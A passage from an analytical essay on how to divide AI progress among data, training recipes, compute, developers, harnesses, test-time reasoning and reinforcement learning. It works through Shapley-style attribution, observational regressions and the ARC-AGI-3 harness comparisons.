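A rough calculation shows how much the interaction could matter. Suppose the separate gains start from 2019, so that the 12.0 uses the 2019 recipe and the 3.7 uses the 2019 data. The joint gain of 15 then divides as follows, with shares in logarithms:

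| Order of counting | Data | Recipes | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, then recipes | 12.0 times | 1.25 times | 92% |
| Recipes, then data | 4.0 times | 3.7 times | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 7.0 times | 2.1 times | 72% |

Patel and Han don't state which recipe or data set they held fixed, so the table is an illustration and not a result of their experiment. If they held the other factor at its 2025 level instead, the first two rows would swap their orders, but the range would still be 52% to 92%. If the baseline fell between those years, the shares could not be calculated from these numbers.

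Under these assumptions, data accounts for at least half the gain in both orders, which narrowly supports the article's title. A joint rate of 1.54 times a year instead of 1.57 would put the lower share below 50%. The claim that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes does not hold, because that ratio compares two separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, and neither order divides the joint gain in that proportion. Data's factor is almost ten times the recipes' factor in one order and about 1.1 times in the other.

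A developer who already has the 2025 data would want to know how much a better recipe improves results on that data, and the grid includes the runs needed to measure this.

### Scale, tuning and untested components

Both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so the results may not apply to larger models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until unfiltered data worked best. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the creators of one new data set claimed a tenfold gain, although most older web data sets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Good data may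 still help a lot at that scale, but the evidence does not show how much.

Small experiments may instead understate the value of recipes. Many improvements to architecture keep large training runs from failing, or let a developer spread a run over thousands of chips. A small model trains without them, so a small experiment shows almost no benefit from them. Patel and Han make this point about their own result, and argue that the main value of better recipes was to make larger amounts of compute usable. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on sequence length, but they trained on sequences of 128 tokens.

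Researchers can test whether small experiments predict the results of larger ones. *DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 data recipes, using small models to predict which of two recipes will be better for a model with a billion parameters. It scores a prediction method by the percentage of pairs for which it picks the better recipe, based on the larger models' results averaged over three seeds. This is the right test for a developer who only has to choose a recipe, but it is too weak for attribution because results from small models could put two recipes in the right order and still greatly overstate the difference between them.

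Tuning affects results at every scale. An experimenter who removes a component but keeps the settings that suit the full system will attribute some of the harm from unsuitable settings to the component's removal. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD, an older optimizer, performed very poorly on transformers when each training step used more than 128 examples. With 64 examples and settings from a recent study, the newer AdamW was less than twice as efficient as SGD. AdamW's measured advantage therefore depends on how thoroughly the experimenter has tuned SGD. The LSTM curve is uncertain for the same reason. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between the exponents. Searching for the best settings at every size soon takes more compute than the experiment.

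An experiment also can't measure the effect of components it leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues took their figures for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) from other studies. At the small scale of their ablations, including these figures raises the joint gain from 7.9 times to about 76 times. But multiplying the gains assumes that these three components don't interact with one another or with the components the researchers tested. The same assumption failed for the transformer's own parts. Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning or other training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

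Companies may not have published some of the most important changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Experiments with public recipes from 2025 or earlier can't show whether the faster drop came from data, algorithms or compute. OpenAI could find out by training its older recipes on its newer data, and its newer recipes on its older data, with the same compute.

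## Dividing progress across many models among compute, algorithms, data and developer

Released models cover a far wider range of compute than the small experiments on recipes and data, so researchers also use them to estimate what has driven progress. In these observational studies, they collect each model's test performance, training compute and release date, and sometimes its developer and amount of training data. They fit a formula to these figures and use it to estimate how much of the variation in performance among the models, or of the gap between two of them, to attribute to each factor.

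Using release date as a proxy for algorithm quality means crediting algorithms with any advantage later models have over earlier ones with the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that additional labour and capital can't explain. The gain credited to algorithms also includes the effect of any errors in the compute figures.

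A simpler method is to choose a score and track how much compute a model needs to reach it each year. The result depends heavily on the score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly this compute fell for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The compute needed to classify 60% of the images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while for 88% it halved every 0.67 months. Early models could have reached an easy target with somewhat more compute, but they might not have reached a hard one with any realistic amount.

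Comparing models released close together can give even stranger results. In a 2026 newsletter post for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

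### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided a fixed target by fitting one formula to more than a hundred image classifiers:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α₂ × (year − 2012) + α₃ × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β₂ × (year − 2012) + β₃ × log(number of training images)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a model needs both a high C and a high D to be accurate. C rises with compute and D rises with data. Both also rise with the date, which represents algorithms that make better use of compute or data. The ratio of α₂ to α₃ gives the amount of extra compute that would match a year of progress. By this measure, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

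To divide the gap between an old model and a new one, they replaced the old model's date, compute and data with the new model's, one at a time. They recognized that each factor's share depends on the order of replacement and took the Shapley average over all six orders. These are four of their eleven comparisons:

| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
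| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's summary of the paper rounds the overall result to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. That is close to the result of comparing AlexNet with ViT-H/14, but the average of all eleven comparisons is 43%, 41% and 17%. The shares depend on the models compared, so neither set of numbers describes image classification in general. The choice of scale matters much less here. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds, no share moved by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

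### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and added the passage of time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(a × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(b × (Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. N is the number of parameters, and the term A / N_eff^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of them. D is the number of training tokens, and the term with B is the extra loss from having limited data. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β, where α and β determine how quickly each term shrinks.

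Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b represent algorithmic progress. If b is 0.7, for example, training on a billion tokens has the same effect as training on about two billion a year earlier (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0). Effective compute is the compute that older algorithms would need for the same result. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

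Ho and colleagues had usable data on 231 models, all with published or newly measured results on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly news articles. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted held-out models well, with an R-squared of 0.91. It leaves out E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data. They estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

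Versions in which the exponents change over time fitted nearly as well, with R-squared values of 0.88 to 0.91. The data are therefore not enough to determine whether an algorithm helps equally at every scale or, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments, helps more as compute grows.

The paper gives two estimates of compute's contribution. In its accounting of effective compute, algorithms contributed a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, and physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues describe compute's share as slightly under two-thirds, though on a logarithmic scale it is 58%.

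They also used Shapley values to divide the predicted improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an early type of language model, to GPT-3 among four causes. More parameters account for 48.6% and more data for 32.4%, or 81% together. More efficient use of data accounts for 16.8% and more efficient use of parameters for 2.1%.

Part of the difference comes from the models compared. The 58% is based on the general growth of training compute across the field, while the 81% is based on the sizes of two particular models. The full data set covers more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. If two models differed by a factor of 10⁸ in compute and 22,000 in algorithms, compute's share would be 65% on a logarithmic scale.

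The rest comes from which quantity they divided. Suppose developers use 1,000 times as many parameters and better algorithms multiply effective data by 1,000. Each change contributes half the growth in effective compute. But if the parameter term of the loss starts at 3, the data term starts at 1, and each thousandfold increase divides its term by three, then parameters lower the loss by 2 and algorithms lower it by 0.67. Parameters therefore account for 75% of the improvement in loss.

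Ho and colleagues divided the improvement in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors change. In the same example, perplexity falls from 54.6 to 3.8. Parameters account for 93% of the fall if they increase before the algorithms improve and 48% if they increase afterwards, for an average of 70%. The paper's table gives only such averages, so a reader can't tell how much order matters for GPT-3.

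The shares also depend on which starting and ending models are compared. Scaling accounts for 59% of the improvement from the 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but 95% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 in 2019. Ho and colleagues conclude that the relative contribution of algorithms has diminished. Algorithms received less credit because compute was growing so quickly, not because algorithmic progress slowed. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace at several dates and found, if anything, slightly faster algorithmic progress in later years.

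Their estimate for the transformer shows how much the choice of formula can affect the result. They added a term that lowers transformers' loss by a fixed percentage relative to other models, and estimated that percentage at 4.6%. This is equivalent to about 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or roughly 20% of the algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues credited the switch from LSTMs to transformers with 72% of the gain in their experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' curves let the transformer's advantage grow with compute, while in the observational formula it hardly changes, from 6.6 times at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 times at 10²⁵. Neither group had LSTMs trained at those scales to check against.

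These estimates cover only pretraining and only the period before 2024. They count better data as algorithmic progress because the formula can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better. Ho and colleagues also warn against extrapolating, since no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

### Differences between developers

A formula with only compute and date treats all models released on the same day as equally well made. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added the developer. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They adjusted the scores for random guessing and fitted this regression:

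ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here y is the score as a fraction, so the left side is its log-odds. The period effect represents progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the same for all of one company's models and represents that company's own techniques, data and engineering. The residual is whatever remains, such as the effect of how the developer fine-tuned a particular model. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79.

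Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains about a third of the differences among models and 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models, the best-scoring models of their time. Both figures come from the same regression, and they are consistent because they are shares of different quantities.

| Outcome | Compute's contribution |
|---|---|
| Variance in log-odds across all 809 models | 32% |
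| Score of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period | 77% |
| Score of GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period | 88% |
| Gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | +2.9 out of +2.5 log-odds |
| Change between the first and the smallest model to score at least 15% | −1.4 out of +0.1 log-odds |

The 32% is a Shapley share of R-squared. Most of the 809 models are far from the frontier, and models with similar compute often have very different scores. The regression leaves 47% of the variance unexplained. GPT-4.5 had an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so compute can account for most of the gap between these two models while explaining much less of the variation across all 809.

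Compute contributes 2.9 to the gap between them, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the residual contributes −1.3. Compute accounts for more than the whole gain because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the other terms predict. The last row of the table compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress contributes 0.7 and the developer 0.8, which makes up for the lower compute.

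The percentages for single models, 77% and 88%, also depend on a baseline, the amount of compute the analyst counts as zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the baseline is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A baseline of 10²² FLOP would instead give 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5. The gain between the two models doesn't depend on the baseline because it cancels out.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took the figure from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the sizes of proprietary models, and they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times lower, the same coefficients would put compute's contribution at about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the residual would rise by the same amount.

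They repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period and compute's contribution 1.5. Their table gives the total gain as 2.5, but its four components add up to 1.2, and the two models' scores imply 1.8. Compute is still the largest contributor, but its precise share can't be determined from the table.

The paper's introduction attributes 14 to 18% of the differences among models to developers, while its results section gives 14 to 34%. The 14 to 18% range fits the two samples that include models of all sizes. Among all 809 models, R-squared is 0.526 and compute accounts for 0.32, which leaves about 0.21 for developers and shared progress together. The same subtraction leaves about 0.19 for the 122 models from ten major developers.

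A developer share of 34% must therefore come from one of the other two samples, which Mertens and colleagues made by splitting those 122 models into a high-compute half and a low-compute half. Compute varies less within each half than across all 122 models, so it explains a smaller share and the developer can explain a larger one. The higher developer share does not show that any company's techniques had a larger effect.

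The effects of individual companies are more informative, but some are very imprecise. Compared with small developers, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 550 if we treat the coefficient for compute as exact. We therefore can't tell from the regression whether OpenAI had better techniques than a small developer, even though the combined effect of all developers is clear.

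Some of a company's apparent efficiency may also come from compute missing from the data. Developers can train a small model on text generated by a large one, and the usual accounting includes only the small model's training. Mertens and colleagues count the use of such teacher models as part of a company's technology. Ho cites Microsoft's Phi models in his post for Epoch AI as a good example of what synthetic data can achieve, and the use of such data may help explain Microsoft's lead.

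The sample is also less varied than its 809 models suggest. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and the researchers identified only 211 base models behind 770 entries on the leaderboard they used. They calculated standard errors by developer, which allows for some of this overlap. But the estimate of shared progress still changes a lot with the sample. Across all 809 models, it is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5 between the first and last periods. Among the major developers alone, the coefficients imply a factor of 2.2, and the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

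### Why developers' choices bias the estimates

Newer models also tend to use more compute in these studies, which Ho and colleagues list as a limitation. When they excluded transformers, leaving about half the data, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that algorithm quality differs among developers at any given time, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The part of algorithm quality that the date doesn't capture may therefore correlate with compute or data, a problem that a larger sample of models would not solve.

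The bias can go in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the regression attributes some of the benefit of those algorithms to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with better algorithms may need little compute to release a leading model, while its rivals need large training runs to catch up. The regression then underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates algorithmic progress.

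Whitfill derives the bias for a simplified scaling law with only one input, the amount of data. His result can be rearranged as:

estimated rate + g = (true rate + g) × v / (v + s)

All quantities are in natural logarithms. The input's yearly growth is g, its variance among models of the same date is v, and its covariance with the hidden part of algorithm quality is s. The estimate is right if s is zero.

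Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 2.7 a year, so the true rate is 1 in natural logs, and the input roughly quadruples every year, so g is 1.4. Models of the same date typically differ from the average by a factor of about 7 in the input and 2.7 in hidden quality, so the standard deviations are 2 and 1.

| Correlation between the input and hidden quality | s | Estimated yearly gain from algorithms |
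|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 6.0 times |
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 times |

Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dates and data sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues, setting true progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously because they depend on how much hidden quality varies.

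No one knows the direction of the bias in practice, but Whitfill offers one piece of evidence. The exponent β, which measures how quickly loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from released models. Because the yearly rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

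A ninefold overestimate is hard to reconcile with the experiments described earlier. Dividing the rate of 0.99 a year by nine gives growth of about 12% a year, or a factor of 3.4 from 2012 to 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer in small models, without counting improvements in data. The experiments don't rule out a smaller overestimate.

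Adding developer effects, as Mertens and colleagues did, removes the bias caused by lasting differences between companies. It doesn't correct for a company improving its algorithms faster than its rivals, or saving its best methods for particular models. Such differences may be large. Even after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, although some of that spread must come from errors in the compute estimates.

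Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, researchers could look for an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A delayed delivery of chips might qualify if the developer didn't use the delay to improve its methods.

In his post for Epoch AI, Ho accepted the criticism and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He agreed that his formula wrongly gave every developer the same software quality at any given time. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, which made little difference to the results. Updated data left the central estimate at about 3 times a year but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times, compared with between 1.8 and 6.3 times when the original interval for the halving time is converted to the same measure.

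### How fast software improves

Ho still thinks that software, meaning algorithms and data together, reduces the compute needed for a given capability severalfold each year. Studies using different methods and some direct comparisons between models support similar conclusions. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. From this, Ho calculates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

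His best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×. He says the guess might change from day to day. It is a personal judgement rather than the result of a regression. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate its trend reliably.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), avoids much of the selection problem by using data from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same text and the same eight chips. The organizers keep the model's size nearly constant, so a contributor with better algorithms can't choose to train a much larger or smaller one. Gundlach finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, starting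 from a reproduction of GPT-2. Including better data and better ways of using it raises this factor to about 2.2, though he considers the contribution of data much less certain.

The speedrun competition has its own biases. Contributors tune their methods to one small model and one target, so some of the improvements may not work elsewhere. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold total gain, compared with 2.9-fold in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The speedrun also misses methods that help only at large scale.

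| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Compute to train a small model on fixed data |
| Gundlach, with data | 2.2 times | The same, including better data and its use |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 times | Training compute for image classifiers |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | Pretraining compute for language models, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 |
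| Ho's guess in 2026 | 10 times | All training compute, including post-training |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain converted to a yearly rate, using the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. A yearly rate makes the gain look steadier than they found it to be, because all of it appears between the first and second of the three periods.

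Similar numbers in the table don't necessarily confirm one another. A rate that excludes data should be lower than one that includes it, and an estimate of progress shared by all developers excludes whatever each company kept to itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) places the vision and language estimates beside a figure for inference, the running of a trained model. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on difficult science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for open-weight models, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. But a developer can lower that price without saving any training compute, for example by training a small model for longer.

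Recent work therefore still relies heavily on training estimates from data that end in 2023 or earlier, and the choice among them matters a great deal. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments might restrict dangerous models by limiting training compute, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for software progress. To offset two years of that progress, a government would have to lower its limit by a factor of 9 at the low end and 3,600 at the high end.

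Researchers also multiply these rates by others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from greater spending and 3 times from algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of this growth before rounding. That share describes past growth. It doesn't show that progress would continue at 3 times a year if compute stopped growing, because the calculation assumes that the algorithmic rate doesn't depend on the growth of compute.

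*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects that assumption, citing the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. In the usual formula, capability is algorithm quality multiplied by training compute. The paper offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Under this alternative, if compute stopped growing, capability would keep rising for a while and then level off. An analyst who had seen only years of growing compute would credit algorithms alone with gains that also needed more compute.

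The same paper also gives a reason the levelling-off might not happen. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning larger training runs. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small amounts of compute, as some university researchers already do. Records of released models can't show how much progress that search would produce, because compute was growing throughout the period they cover.

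## Separating the model from the harness, the test-time budget and prior exposure

A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the harness, on how much the model reasons during the test (its test-time budget), and on whether the model or the people who built its harness have seen the test before. All of these may have changed when a developer announces that a new system beats the last one. Studies of released models usually treat the score as a property of the model alone.

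ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, published an unusually clear example in September 2026. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's new model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarize conversations that grow too long, which is called "compaction".

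| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, both belong to Astra, so none of the 37-point gap between them is an improvement in the model. The two runs differed in effort setting as well as harness, with one using max effort and the other high. With max effort in both, the harness adds 35.9 points.

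Effort and harness also interact. Going from no effort in the Standard harness to max effort in the Provider Adapter adds 63.4 points. The harness accounts for 57% of this gain if effort changes first and 97% if the harness does. Much of the interaction comes from the 100% ceiling on scores, which leaves effort little to add in the better harness. In log-odds, the harness's shares are closer, at 77% and 82%, but they are sensitive to small changes in score. They would be 85% and 53% if the max run had scored 99.9%, as the high run did.

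Reasoning effort is also a poor measure of the test-time budget. In the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791 and the run with max effort cost $26,098, possibly because a model that thinks more before acting wastes fewer actions.

ARC Prize would need to test all four combinations of preserved reasoning and compaction, at the same effort, to separate their contributions to the harness effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar harness comparison for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and replacing truncation with compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth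 of the output tokens. OpenAI credits both settings but gives a score only for the two together. They may well interact, because retained reasoning makes conversations longer, which leaves more text to compact.

### Astra and the model before it

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one.

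| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's announcement has no Provider Adapter score for Sol. OpenAI's own test of Sol can't supply it, because that test used the public games and the scores in this table come from the unpublished Semi-Private set. If the model changes first, it accounts for 54.9 of the 90.8 points between the top left and bottom right of the table, or 60%. Calculating its share if it changes second requires the missing score. On the public games, OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's score, adding 25 points. If they also tripled it on the Semi-Private set, the missing score would be about 22%, and the new model would account for 84% of the gain. If they added 25 points instead, the model would account for 72%. Its share would fall below half only if Sol scored above 53% with the Provider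 Adapter. The new model therefore probably accounts for most of the gain in either order, although its exact share is unknown.

The two harnesses also serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available to them. If so, the harness effect is partly a training effect, because a model trained differently might lose less when the harness discards its reasoning.

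Using one interface for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute centered on whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features of the interface used for Anthropic's Claude models.

### Studies that cross models with harnesses

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers nine benchmarks, from web research to programming. For all but one, it used a harness that earlier researchers had built for that benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the harness's effect from the benchmark's. It also tried a general-purpose harness on three benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reanalyses 29,923 runs from the leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. Many combinations are missing, so comparing the models and harnesses that appear on several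 benchmarks can only partly separate the effects. Adding more tasks would make the existing scores more precise but not fill in the missing combinations.

Some studies find that the model matters much more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a regression that estimates an effect for each model and each harness and adjusts for benchmark difficulty. The estimated model effects span a range 5.2 times as wide as the harness effects. Part of that difference may arise because the data include more models than harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* describes the data as covering nine models and four harnesses, and even if both varied equally, nine would typically span about 1.4 times as wide a range as four. The regression also has no interaction term, so it can't show whether a harness helps some models more than others.

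Bandel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Exgentic, which compared five agent architectures and five models on six benchmarks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) summarizes Exgentic as finding that model choice explained more of the variation among closed-source systems than architecture did, although architecture still made a difference for a given model.

In contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that for long tasks and frontier models of comparable ability, changing the harness often affects scores at least as much as changing the model. This claim and the Harbor-Index result can both be true, because scores vary less between models when the comparison includes only similar ones. The claim is more relevant to choosing between two leading models, and the Harbor-Index result to choosing between a leading model and a cheap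 small one.

These comparisons also depend on how the interaction is counted. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models and harnesses on medical tasks, divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs. Its "harness share" adds the interaction to the harness's own part. Suppose the model accounts for 60% of the variation, the harness for 25% and the interaction for 15%. The harness share is then 40%, but a model share defined in the same way would be 75%, and the two would add up to 115%. The study also reports the interaction separately, which avoids this double counting.

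*Harness-Bench* (2026) examines whether the best choice of harness depends on the model by running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.73). On another, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. We therefore can't conclude that better models generally depend less on their harness. The study also compares choosing one harness for all models with choosing one for each model, and measures the benefit on tasks that weren't used to make the choice. This is a good test because the best of seven harnesses leads partly by luck, and that part of its lead disappears on new tasks.

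*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. Unlike some interactions, a reversal doesn't depend on the scale, because any scale that gives better results higher scores preserves the ranking within each harness. The ranking of harnesses can stay the same even when the ranking of models reverses. For example, if one model scores 50 and 60 in two harnesses and another scores 55 and 58, the models change places but the second harness is better for both. The paper recommends using a shared harness when the model isn't known in advance, and choosing the harness based on the model's own results when it is.

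We also need an estimate of noise to interpret how often two models swap ranks between harnesses, because two equally good models would swap in about half of all harness comparisons by chance.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have made much more use of reinforcement learning (RL), which here means training a model by rewarding correct answers. Models trained this way also tend to write longer chains of reasoning before answering. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord tries to separate these two sources of improvement using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. He finds that it typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute for reasoning at test time.

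This compares rates, so it doesn't show how much of the past gain came from RL and how much from inference compute. If the two effects add up, and a developer increases RL compute a million-fold and inference compute a hundred-fold, RL accounts for 60% of the gain, even though each tenfold increase in RL compute helps only half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord points out that such large increases in RL were possible only because developers started from a very low base.

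Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, takes up the question of shares directly. His view is that RL improves answers of a fixed length somewhat, but that most of the gain comes from enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, the split depends on the order of counting. Here are some invented scores for a model before and after RL:

| | Short budget | Long budget |
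|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 35% |
| After RL | 40% | 70% |

The total gain is 40 points. If RL comes first, it adds 10 points and the longer budget adds 30. If the longer budget comes first, it adds 5 points and RL adds 35. RL's share is therefore either 25% or 88%. Before RL, the model gained little from the longer budget because it hadn't learned to use it.

Measuring RL's benefit at a fixed length and crediting the rest of the gain to inference puts RL first. That order suits Ord's interest in costs, because a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In this example, most of the gain is available only to users who pay for long answers. A developer deciding whether to do the RL training at all would care about the 35 points it adds at the long budget. Comparing the models at the same budget therefore gives a benefit of 10 points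 at the short budget and 35 at the long one. If the budget isn't fixed, reasoning length is a mediator, and comparing the models as users find them measures RL's total effect.

Some critics reply that RL makes models much better at the same budget, or that the recent growth in reasoning length is a one-off. Others object that comparisons between public models can't separate gains from training and gains from a larger test-time budget, because the base model, the later training and the test settings all change between releases. They also point out that developers can train new models on the best long answers of old ones, so compute used for inference on the old models contributes to a training gain in the new ones. To measure the two effects separately, a developer would have to train one base model with different amounts of RL and test each version at several fixed budgets.

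Holding the test-time budget constant requires choosing a unit to measure it in. When OpenAI changed Sol's harness, the model scored higher with fewer output tokens, so a comparison at equal output tokens would probably have favoured the new harness even more.

### Prior exposure to the test

A model may also score higher because it was trained on the test questions, which researchers call contamination, or because it practiced the same kind of task. Practice can teach a real skill, but it makes comparisons misleading if one model has had more of it. *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes this problem.

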